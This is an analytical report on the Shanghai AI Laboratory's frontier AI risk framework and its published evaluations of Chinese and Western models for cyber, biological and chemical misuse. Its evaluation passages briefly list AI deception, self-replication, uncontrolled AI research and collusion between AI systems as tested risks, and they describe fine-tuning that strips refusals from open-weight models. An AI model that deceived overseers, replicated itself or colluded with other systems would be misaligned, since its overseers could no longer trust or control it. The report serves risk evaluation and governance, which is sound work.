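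The two organisations published version 1.0 of the framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. The laboratory's project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also lists "F1.5", which is a report on tests of newer models rather than a version of the framework. In it, Liu and colleagues still cite version 1.0. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues added a companion for open-weight models. It keeps the limits from version 2.0 but changes the rules that work only while a developer controls access to its model.

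### Six stages

A developer following the framework goes through six stages:

1. In risk identification, it works out how its model could contribute to severe harm. The framework has four categories of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks from widespread use. For misuse, the threat comes from malicious outsiders.
2. It adopts thresholds. Red lines mark outcomes it will not accept, and yellow lines give early warning of them.
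3. In risk analysis, it tests the model to see whether it has crossed a yellow line. This work starts before development and continues after release.
4. In risk evaluation, it puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The name is confusing, because an "evaluation" in AI safety is usually a test, while here it is the decision after the test.
5. In risk mitigation, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable. For a yellow-zone model on the company's own servers, version 2.0 recommends checking customers' identities, restricting what goes into and comes out of the model, and overseeing where people use it.
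6. In risk governance, it sets up risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability to make sure that the other stages happen.

Google DeepMind's current framework follows a similar sequence, from identifying risks to deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after mitigation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does much the same. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because the sequence is common in ordinary risk management. Tse and colleagues cite an international standard on risk assessment when they describe the identification stage.

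### The AI-45° Law

According to Concordia AI, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, suggested the red and yellow lines at the World AI Conference in 2024, when he first presented his "45-degree law". Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) set out the idea more fully that December in *Towards AI-45° Law*.

Yang and colleagues hold that AI safety should improve as quickly as AI capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, equal progress makes a 45-degree line. They allow some departure from the line, but they think safety has fallen far behind. They put the red lines in the lower right of the graph, where systems are very capable and not very safe.

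Yang and colleagues took their red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings led by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. The red lines therefore did not come only from the West. The five are autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks and deception. Those on weapons and cyberattacks are the closest to misuse.

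The yellow line draws more on the work of a Western company, Anthropic. Yang and colleagues write that it should "complement and extend" existing ways of assessing safeguards, and give Anthropic's responsible scaling policies as the example. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous safety measures. The reference to Anthropic is stronger evidence of Western influence than anything in the AIIA Commitments, where the evidence is mostly similar wording.

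A developer cannot locate either line on the graph because neither axis has units. Stretching the safety axis alone could move a model from below the 45-degree line to above it. The Shanghai Framework keeps the red and yellow lines but ties them to specific outcomes and scenarios, which is much more useful.

The slogan has support in government, though. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, cited the 45-degree law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. It would have been awkward for him to praise a foreign company's policy in the same way.

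### E-T-C analysis

To find the scenarios, a developer considers three things together:

- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model. It includes their field, the local laws, and any oversight of what they do.
- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It may be a malicious user, a careless operator or the model itself.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do, without extra safeguards, that makes the harm possible. The most important capabilities are bottlenecks, meaning those whose presence or absence most directly decides whether an attacker can succeed.

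In the laboratory's July 2025 test report, Liu and colleagues use this analysis to distinguish red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. As a hypothetical example, a red line might be the release of a dangerous pathogen. A corresponding yellow line could combine a freely downloadable model (E), an extremist with some laboratory training (T), and the model's ability to explain why an experiment failed (C).

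OpenAI's thresholds depend mainly on capability, while E-T-C thresholds also depend on how people will access the model. Under E-T-C, the same model can therefore be acceptable on a monitored server and unacceptable as a download.

This approach suits China's open-weight developers because it makes them count the risks of losing control of a model once its weights are released. But a company that wants to launch a dangerous model on its own servers can describe its customers as trustworthy and its monitoring as strict, making the model look safer than a capability test alone would.

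Tse and colleagues add a fourth consideration, societal resilience (R), a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Mandatory checks on synthetic DNA orders and better defences for computer networks would both raise it. In their account, a model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together "outpace what R can absorb".

None of the four factors has a unit, so they can't be used as a literal formula. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each, and they accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model. They also refer to the resilience of a single "receiving society", but an open-weight model reaches every country at once, and a pathogen can cross borders. Strict DNA checks in China would not help much if an attacker could order from a supplier in another country.

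### Biological, chemical and cyber lines

The framework sets separate lines for each kind of risk. The laboratory's July 2025 tests indicate what its researchers treat as a warning sign in practice. The Western thresholds in the table are the closest equivalents.

| Hazard | What the laboratory measures | Nearest Western threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols; what it knows about hazardous biology and how well it reasons about it; whether it refuses to share this | Significantly enabling people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats |
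| Chemical | What it knows about hazardous chemistry and how well it reasons about it; whether it refuses to share this | OpenAI's High: meaningful help for novices in creating a known chemical threat |
| Cyber | Whether it can break into servers in hacking contests; whether it can go from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit by itself | OpenAI's High: could enable working exploits for unknown flaws, or assist stealthy intrusions |

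The Western biological threshold comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which found slight variations of it in most published company frameworks. Frontier Model Forum adds that a model should be compared with other available resources, so the threshold is about uplift.

The laboratory's tests measure something close to what these thresholds describe, but not the same thing. The protocol test is the best of the biological and chemical ones, because people trying to make a weapon have to get experiments to work, and knowing why one failed is harder than looking up a fact. Liu and colleagues write that help with protocols could lower the technical barriers to developing complex biological weapons. But the test measures only what the model can do, not the uplift that the Western threshold is about. Liu and colleagues say they would need more detailed threat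 modelling to draw firmer conclusions about biology and chemistry.

Chemistry had no practical test of this kind in July 2025, so the chemical results reveal even less about uplift.

The cyber comparison is the closest, since turning a vulnerability into a working exploit is much of what OpenAI's High level describes. OpenAI specifies previously unknown flaws, but Liu and colleagues' description of their test does not. An exploit for a known flaw can still do a lot of damage, because many organisations are slow to install fixes.

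### Nuclear and radiological risks

Liu and colleagues tested seven risk areas under version 1.0 of the framework: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biology, chemistry, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Neither list includes nuclear or radiological weapons.

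Some Western developers' frameworks also leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes only for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy omit nuclear and radiological weapons too. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most frameworks cover all four CBRN risks, as Google DeepMind's does.

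The framework leaves out nuclear weapons, although TC260's guidance warns about them, so the laboratory did not simply copy the state's list. There are reasonable grounds for the omission, since a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which governments guard closely and a chatbot can't supply. This argument is less convincing for radiological weapons, because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources that are easier to steal than enriched uranium.

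### Green, yellow and red zones

A model's zone determines what its developer should do next. Tse and colleagues had to rewrite the rules for open-weight models, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer check users' identities or filter their requests.

| Zone | General rule | Rule for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices, if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and modified versions |
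| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Restrict or stage the release: for example, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately mitigated | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises a company framework with a similar three-part scheme. The company releases a model that gives no significant uplift, holds back one that does, and stops developing one that can "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario. The Shanghai rule is less strict for the highest-risk models, because suspending "development and/or deployment" lets a developer keep working on a red-zone model as long as customers can't use it. That work might be on safeguards, but the rule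 doesn't limit it to that. Thieves could also steal a red-zone model that was never released.

The green-zone rule for open weights is the strictest part of the companion. A developer has to consider "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants", so good behaviour by the original model is not enough. This addresses the weakness of refusal training, which is that fine-tuning can remove it.

Version 1.0's general rules did not fit existing practice well. Of the 18 models in the July 2025 tests, 13 were already available for download. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that most of the 18 were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, but it was too late to move the downloadable ones to "controlled deployment". To address this, the companion document recommends doing more before release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only suggest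 that others, such as the sites that host models, respond.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a model with 70 billion parameters and wants to publish the weights. The model can provide extensive information about dangerous pathogens, finds 70% of the mistakes in a set of faulty laboratory protocols, and refuses only half of the harmful requests from testers. The model and all the numbers are invented.

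The company starts with the deployment environment, which is about as permissive as it can be. Once the model is published, anyone can run it on their own hardware, in any country and for any purpose. The company won't be able to close accounts, check logs or recall the model.

The company then considers who might cause harm. Tse and colleagues describe four groups:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They can use tricks that other people have published to get around refusals, although a model that refuses only half the time may not need any.
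- Skilled developers can retrain parts of the model on a single machine with free tools.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build it into larger systems.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the company's own.

A company that releases a model for download has to plan for the most capable of these four groups, because all four can get it on the same day. With a hosted service, it could admit some groups and exclude others.

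This affects how the company measures the model's capability. The model's weak refusals matter little, since a skilled developer could remove strong ones too. The company therefore has its staff retrain a copy to be as useful as possible for dangerous biology, then repeats the protocol test on that copy. Suppose the copy finds 80% of the mistakes.

That number means little without a comparison. If the best model already available for download also finds 80%, the company's release adds little risk. The example assumes that model finds only 50%, in which case the release could make a real difference to somebody stuck on a failed experiment.

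The company also considers society's defences, such as checks on DNA orders. These might stop some attackers after the model has helped them, but the company can't rely on the checks because not all suppliers make them.

The model is not green, because a green rating requires acceptable risk from modified versions too, including the retrained copy. Whether it is yellow or red depends on how close it brings an attacker to the unacceptable outcome. Suppose the copy corrects individual steps well but fails whenever testers ask it to plan the whole process. The company decides that it has crossed a yellow line but not a red one.

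The company should therefore not publish the weights for now. It can host the model with identity checks, filters and monitoring, and give vetted biologists access to look for problems its own staff missed.

To make publication safer, the company could remove the most dangerous material from the training data and train the model again. This is expensive because it largely means building a new model. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any significant change to the training data, so the company would also have to repeat the biological tests. If a retrained copy of the new model did no better than existing tools, the company could move the new model to green and publish its weights.

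The rule is least clear about what happens if the company delays release but does nothing else. "Staged release" is one of the yellow-zone options, and it can end with the model's weights on a public website. The delay helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the danger, for example if DNA suppliers improve their checks or researchers find a fix.

Waiting could also make the release look safer on paper. Tse and colleagues recommend the most thorough testing for models that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter testing for those well below them. As closed models improve, the company's model would fall into the lighter category while keeping all of its biological knowledge. Comparing it with other models makes sense where attackers can use those models. But a closed model with good filters would give a would-be bioterrorist little help,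 so it shouldn't make an unfiltered download seem harmless. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up, and recommend that developers periodically review their thresholds.

### Who has to follow it?

The Shanghai Framework is voluntary. Concordia AI describes it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. It isn't a law or a national standard, and companies have not signed it, unlike the AIIA Commitments. The 18 models in the July 2025 tests came from seven companies, and a yellow-zone rating did not oblige a company to do anything. The laboratory also develops models, including SafeWork-R1, but none of them were among the 18.

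According to Zhou's page at Tsinghua University, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the July 2025 work by Liu and colleagues. The page doesn't name them, and "adopted" could mean anything from using the tests to citing the report. The claim doesn't cover companies, whose adoption would matter most for misuse.

The best evidence of company interest comes from Zhipu. Three Zhipu employees worked on the companion with Concordia AI, making Zhipu the only commercial developer directly involved in writing these rules. Tse and colleagues also present the company's GLM-5.3 model as an example of staged release. They report that Zhipu cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. Zhipu then widened access, including through its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

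This closely resembles what the framework recommends for a yellow-zone model. It is also a commercial disadvantage for a company that competes partly by giving its models away. But Zhipu announced the release in August 2026, three months before the companion appeared, so it could not have been following the companion's published table. The companion's recommendation may instead have been based on Zhipu's practice. Zhipu could have used version 2.0, which came out in July, but Tse and colleagues do not report that it did, or which zone it put GLM-5.3 in.

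Zhipu contributed to the companion, so it also has an interest in how its release looks. The account of GLM-5.3 relies on the company's statement and omits the results Zhipu used to decide to publish the weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the staged release reduced the danger or only delayed it. Zhipu also doesn't appear to have published its own framework.

A Chinese developer could adopt the framework's red and yellow lines and still follow state guidance. Tse and colleagues cite TC260 in support of their approach, including its call for model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. However, telling users that bioterrorism is prohibited will not deter many people who intend to commit it.

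### The five tests

| Test | Shanghai Framework, with the companion for open weights |
|---|---|
| Names the hazard | Yes for biological, chemical and cyber risks. No for nuclear and radiological risks |
| Sets a threshold | Yes. Each of the three hazards has its own lines |
| Requires testing against it | Yes, as advice. For open weights, this includes testing copies that the developer has retrained to be dangerous |
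| Attaches a consequence | Yes. The developer restricts a yellow-zone model and suspends work on a red-zone model, its release, or both |
| Provides for publication or outside checking | Yes for open weights, through audits with full access to the model and published evaluation data |

The framework is the only Chinese document examined so far that passes all five tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Its rules for open-weight models are also more specific than the AIIA promise of "appropriate" safety measures, because they require a developer to test what its model could do after other people modify it.

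A pass under the Shanghai Framework means less than a pass at OpenAI, because OpenAI has publicly promised what it will do with its own models and outsiders can object when it breaks that promise. No company has made such a promise under the Shanghai Framework. Zhipu could do so with little extra effort, since it has already staged one release and helped write the rules for the next.

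## What have Chinese evaluators found when testing models for these dangers?

Shanghai AI Laboratory has twice published the results of testing models under its own framework. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The second report, in February 2026, used harder cyber tests and did not retest biology or chemistry. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from many developers.

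### The models and the lines

The July 2025 tests covered 18 models. The eight Chinese models came from only two companies, Alibaba (six) and DeepSeek (two). The other ten came from Meta (four), OpenAI and Anthropic (two each), and Google and Mistral (one each). The tests included no models from Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent, although all four had signed the AIIA Commitments.

Liu and colleagues converted each model's results into a "safety score", where higher is safer. For most tests the score is the failure rate, so a model that solves 25% of the hacking tasks scores 75%. A score below the yellow line triggers an early warning.

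| Test | What the safety score averages | Yellow line | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking contests | Tasks the model failed | 60% | All above it; the lowest was 75% |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Weighted failures | 50% | All above it; the lowest was 58% |
| Biological protocols | Error rates on two tests | 41.3% | All above it; the lowest was about 45% |
| Biological knowledge | Wrong answers and refusals | 55% | 16 of 18 below it |
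| Chemical knowledge | Wrong answers and refusals | 51.3% | 17 of 18 below it |

The biology and chemistry entries in the last column come from applying the laboratory's formulas to its published scores. Liu and colleagues write only that most models crossed the two knowledge lines and that the best models were close to the protocol line.

The protocol line has the clearest justification, because it is the average error rate of human experts on the same two tests. The knowledge lines mix expert scores with round numbers that the laboratory chose, such as a refusal rate of 80%. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they set the two cyber lines. They call the cyber, biological and chemical lines preliminary.

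### Hacking contests and simulated attacks

The hacking tasks came from CyBench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges. In each, the model worked in an isolated environment with standard security tools and tried to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". It had one run per task, with up to three submissions and 30 messages.

DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 25% of the tasks. Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied at 22.5%, while the smallest Meta and Alibaba models solved none. Nearly all the solved tasks had taken the fastest human competitors under 11 minutes, with exceptions at 42 and 132 minutes. Of the 90 successes, 83 came on a model's first submission, so the extra submissions made little difference.

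Liu and colleagues built the second test, PACEbench, because ordinary hacking contests are unrealistic in an important way: contestants know that the target has a flaw. A real attacker has to find out which machines are vulnerable and get past their defences. The first version had 15 scenarios of four kinds:

- Nine had a single known flaw on one machine.
- Three had several machines, some of which might be secure.
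- One required the model to break into one machine and use it to reach others.
- Two put a firewall in front of the target.

Each model had five attempts at each scenario and passed if one succeeded. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 41.7%, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini at 38.3%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score among the open-weight models, at 13.3%, although it came first in the hacking contests. All five proprietary models scored higher than all 13 open-weight ones. No model finished the chained attack or got past the properly configured firewall, though a few got past a badly configured one.

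The difference between DeepSeek's two results is a good reason to run both kinds of test. A company could cite the contest score to show that its model is the most capable, or the PACEbench score to show that it is fairly harmless.

Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that no model crossed the cyber yellow line. But in the conclusions of the cyber section, they say they are "not able to rule out" that frontier models have crossed it, and they recommend stronger safeguards for models near it. The scores support the abstract if the lines are set correctly. The conclusions are more cautious because of doubts about the tests, which did not cover malware generation or advanced social engineering, for example. Someone who read only the abstract would think the laboratory was much more confident about cyber risks than it was.

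The abstract's other claim, that no model crossed a red line, has a similar problem and is weak evidence of safety. For cyber offence, the red line is the ability to cause real-world destruction. Liu and colleagues say that current benchmarks are not comprehensive or realistic enough to assess this properly, and that security experts should make the final judgement.

### Mistakes in laboratory protocols

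The laboratory used two protocol tests. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find a critical error deliberately placed in a protocol. The questions in ProtocolQA are similar but multiple choice.

The table shows these results for some of the stronger models, along with scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The last column shows how often each model refused requests in SOSBench, a set of prompts about biological hazards.

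| Model | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Biological requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% | 60.5% | 43.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 86.3% | 78.9% | 50.4% |
| Alibaba Qwen-3-32b | 18.9% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 67.2% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 64.7% | 87.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.3% | 73.2% | 87.1% | 75.3% | 95.6% |
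| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0% | 69.4% | 85.2% | 79.4% | 64.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | 87.7% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

On BioLP-Bench, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the experts, but the best Chinese model, Alibaba's QwQ-32b, fell well short at 21.6%. On ProtocolQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of any model, only about two points below the experts.

The format may explain much of this. Someone with a failed experiment doesn't get a list of possible explanations, so BioLP-Bench better tests the help an attacker would need. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have been further from expert-level troubleshooting than its ProtocolQA score suggests. But BioLP-Bench is also imperfect, because another AI model grades the answers.

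The laboratory applies its line to the average of the two tests, which hides this difference. No model's average had crossed the line, but Liu and colleagues suspect that some would have if the testers had tried harder to bring out the models' abilities.

### Knowledge and refusals

On WMDP, all 18 models beat the human experts in both biology and chemistry. Even the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, scored 73.5% in biology. This is less alarming than it sounds because the expert scores come from only two people in each subject, who worked without outside resources. A test that all the models pass also can't show which ones are more dangerous.

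The refusal results vary much more. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 12.8% of the SOSBench biological requests. No Chinese model except DeepSeek-R1 refused more than about a third, whereas every foreign model except Mistral's did. Refusal rates were lower still on a set of explicitly harmful chemical questions, where Qwen-2.5-72b refused 1.3% and DeepSeek-V3 3.3%. Foreign models also refused few of these questions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refusing 4.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.4%.

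Turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, could raise or lower its refusal rate. Qwen-3-32b refused 79.1% of one set of harmful biological questions with reasoning off, but only 35.7% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more of the SOSBench requests with reasoning on.

The knowledge lines combine refusals with wrong answers, which makes the yellow-zone result difficult to interpret. A model that got every question about hazardous biology wrong but refused none would have two scores of 100% and two of 0%, for an average of 50%. That is below the 55% line, so the model would get a warning about its biological knowledge despite having shown none.

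The opposite error matters more. Meta's smallest Llama model stayed above both knowledge lines, largely because it refused so many harmful requests. Anyone can download the model and train it to stop refusing, and it would then fall well below both lines. Measuring knowledge and refusals separately would be better for open-weight models.

### Why "cannot rule out" is weaker than "crossed"

Most models scored below the biological and chemical knowledge lines, but Liu and colleagues didn't declare them yellow on that basis because a score is only a proxy for the real yellow line. That line is a threat scenario involving a particular kind of attacker, setting and capability. The score covers part of the capability and doesn't directly measure the attacker or setting.

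"Crossed" would mean that the tests had shown a model to be capable enough to make such a scenario realistic. "Cannot rule out" means that the tests did not establish whether the model was that capable, so caution is probably still warranted.

Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that matching the experts' score on the knowledge test does not prove a model would make an attacker more capable. GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the WMDP questions correctly, but in earlier studies a range of models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet.

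Western companies have acted on similar uncertainty. Liu and colleagues note that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 partly as a precaution, and that OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as "High" for biology and chemistry. The 18 models the laboratory tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini but not Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent, so its results do not cover the systems that most worried their developers.

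The uncertainty can also be reduced, as it was within a month for OpenAI's Astra. The Shanghai laboratory's next published update did not try to reach a firmer finding on biology and chemistry.

### Harder cyber tests in February 2026

Version 1.5 of the test report, by Liu and colleagues, includes a wider range of Chinese developers. The cyber tests covered ten models, six of them Chinese: two from ByteDance and one each from Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. There was no DeepSeek model this time.

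PACEbench 2.0 added 17 scenarios, bringing the total to 32. Of the 32, 17 have a single flaw, seven have several machines, five are chained attacks and three have up-to-date firewalls. The overall score weights the multi-machine and chained scenarios at 30% each and the other two kinds at 20% each.

| Model | Single flaw | Several machines | Chained | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
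| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 13% | 33% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 37% | 7% | 33% | 28.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-max | 35% | 26% | 13% | 0% | 19.0% |
| ByteDance Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 35% | 26% | 7% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Zhipu GLM-4.7 | 41% | 21% | 7% | 0% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 16% | 7% | 0% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33% | 15.3% |
| ByteDance Seed-OSS-36B | 29% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
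| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | 24% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Grok-4 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models led by a clear margin, but the rest of the ranking did not split clearly by country. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-4.7 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Grok-4's score is so low that it may reflect refusals or trouble with the testing tools, though Liu and colleagues do not explain it.

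These scores can't be compared directly with the July ones. Claude's top score fell from 41.7% to 33.5%, but the later score came from a newer model on harder tasks. The cyber section also doesn't set a new yellow line. The old line was a success rate above 50%, which is more difficult to reach on the harder test, so keeping it would let a more capable model remain green.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the threat of advanced autonomous attacks is still low. Their table partly supports this, since no model did well on chained attacks. But parts of the discussion don't match the table. They write that no model succeeded in any firewall scenario, while the table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 scoring 33%, and the overall scores include those successes. They also call Seed-OSS the worst performer, although Grok-4 scored lower.

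Some of these passages repeat the July report almost word for word, so Liu and colleagues may not have fully updated them. The firewall error matters most. If the table is right, three models, including an open-weight Chinese one, got past the kind of defence that had stopped every model in July, and the text should warn of this instead of saying that current systems still can't get past such defences.

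The conclusion was also soon out of date, as Astra's Critical rating in September shows. The February tests may have been accurate for the models available in January, but they are a poor guide to current frontier models.

### A defence for networks, not a safeguard for models

Version 1.5 also proposes a way to use AI for defence. One model, the "red team", attacks a piece of software and records the flaw, the faulty code and the method it used. Another, the "blue team", uses that record to write a fix. Tests then show whether the attack still works and whether the software still functions, and the cycle repeats.

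After five rounds, the blue team had fixed 90% of the test cases. In a comparison system where the models cooperated instead of competing, the software stopped working properly in as many as 60% of cases. The red-and-blue system caused no such failures and used over 18% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine much of the cost of running a model.

This could help companies repair their own software, but it doesn't make the attacking model safer to release. The approach also gives the defender the attacker's notes, which real criminals don't provide. It reduces misuse only if organisations fix their systems before somebody attacks them, and many won't have the staff or money to run it.

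### The unanswered biological and chemical question

The change log for version 1.5 lists five updated areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The overview of risks still includes the biological and chemical tests, but without updates.

Liu and colleagues do not explain this in the change log or in their reasons for updating the report, which are more capable models, the spread of AI agents, new kinds of risk and the growing use of open-weight models. Two of those reasons apply equally to biology. A more capable model may be better at correcting failed experiments, and a downloadable one is harder to control.

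Perhaps the laboratory preferred tests that still separated strong models from weak ones. All 18 models had already beaten the experts on WMDP, so running it again would have revealed little. But the top score on BioLP-Bench was only 45.1%, so that test was still worth repeating. Or the laboratory may have run biological tests and kept the results private, though nothing in version 1.5 suggests this.

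As a result, neither round of testing includes published biological or chemical results for Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, ByteDance or Tencent. The laboratory tested Zhipu's GLM-4.7 on cyberattacks and persuasion but not on the dangers it had been unable to rule out in other models.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI monitors these risks more continuously through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes it as China's first such platform focused on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's reason for building it was that companies' own evaluations lack standard methods and independent checks, while occasional outside tests don't show how risks change over time.

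The platform compares models using a Risk Index. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, showed that the index had risen for cyber, biological and chemical risk. Scores stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. They rose and then fell for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, while Tencent's Hunyuan models had rising scores for biological risk.

GPT and Claude models had low index values even though they were among the most capable available, probably because they had stronger safeguards. The index evidently does not measure capability alone, so a fall in DeepSeek's index could mean that the company improved its refusals without making the model less knowledgeable.

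In May 2026, Concordia AI published the platform's report for the first quarter of the year. Its main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The improvement in misuse safeguards is encouraging compared with the low refusal rates of July 2025, but it does not necessarily make the models less dangerous, especially if they are also becoming more capable.

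Concordia AI is not a model developer and describes its evaluations as independent. However, it later worked with Zhipu on the open-weight framework, which is a reason for other evaluators to repeat the tests.

### From a test score to a real attack

None of the laboratory's tests measures uplift directly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that studies with human participants would measure it most directly and that they used automated tests as a substitute. They also lacked access to private tests that cover more hazardous material, such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

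They call the hacking contests a measure of uplift, but no human attacker took part, so the contests show only what a model can do by itself with a set of tools. That may be enough for cyberattacks, but the lack of human participants is a bigger problem in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) goes beyond multiple-choice questions and tests models on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts on all three. These tasks are closer to the help an attacker might want, but outperforming an expert on a test does not show how much a model would help a novice.

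### How hard the testers tried

The laboratory probably underestimated what some models could do. Liu and colleagues describe their biological and chemical testing as "low-elicitation", meaning they made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities. A determined attacker could try different prompts, give the model more time or connect it to specialist software.

The limits on the hacking contests may have had the same effect. Even strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini sometimes failed because they ran out of turns. Some of those attempts would probably have failed anyway, but a model that needs 40 messages to break into a server is still dangerous if the attacker can wait. AISI found that in 2025 models began completing expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. That is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's finding that models rarely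 got past 11-minute problems, though the two used different tasks and may have tested different models.

The largest omission for open-weight models is that Liu and colleagues tested all 13 only as released. The later guidance for such models recommends retraining a copy to be dangerous and testing that copy. Refusals could also have lowered some knowledge scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 11 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on chemical knowledge, possibly because it declined some questions it could have answered.

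### Shared software is not a shared standard

Liu and colleagues ran the hacking contests and the biological and chemical tests on Inspect, free evaluation software from the UK institute. Inspect manages the prompts, tools, scoring and records of each run. Together with the public question sets, it makes the results much easier for foreign researchers to check and repeat. PACEbench instead uses an agent that the laboratory built itself.

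The laboratory's use of Inspect is stronger evidence of common practice than similar wording in a voluntary pledge, because the laboratory had to install this British software and run the same kinds of test that evaluators use elsewhere. But Inspect doesn't determine which questions to ask, how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, or what score is too high, so two institutions could use it and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

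The testing is also evidence about a state-backed laboratory, not about DeepSeek or Alibaba. The laboratory chose models that were already available, so it didn't need their developers' permission. This protected its independence, but the results came too late to affect the models' original release.

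## What do Chinese companies test and publish, and what do foreign evaluators find?

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their own models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of the models, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of those 31 had a result available by launch day. Foreign evaluators have supplied some of the missing results, mostly on cyberattacks. They estimate that the best Chinese models are a few months behind the leading American ones, and they found the Chinese models' safeguards easy to get around.

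### Untested or just unpublished?

SemiAnalysis counted toxicity and privacy tests as safety results if the company gave a specific result for a named model, so published weapons and cyber tests are probably much rarer than 3.6%. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

The percentage is harder to interpret. The count goes back to 2021, when few models could have helped anyone with a weapon, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. If a company releases a model in six sizes and tests only the largest, that could count as one disclosure out of six. The missing dangerous-capability tests are better evidence because they concern the models for which such tests matter most.

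SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, but the companies may have tested some of them privately, as DeepSeek and Zhipu reportedly have. CAICT also runs safety evaluations with members of the AI Industry Alliance and launched a new round in 2026. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* praises the programme's regular updates but notes that the latest announcement has few details.

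A company may therefore have run tests even if it published nothing about them. The clearest case of testing that wasn't done is at Zhipu, which says it never commissioned outside testing.

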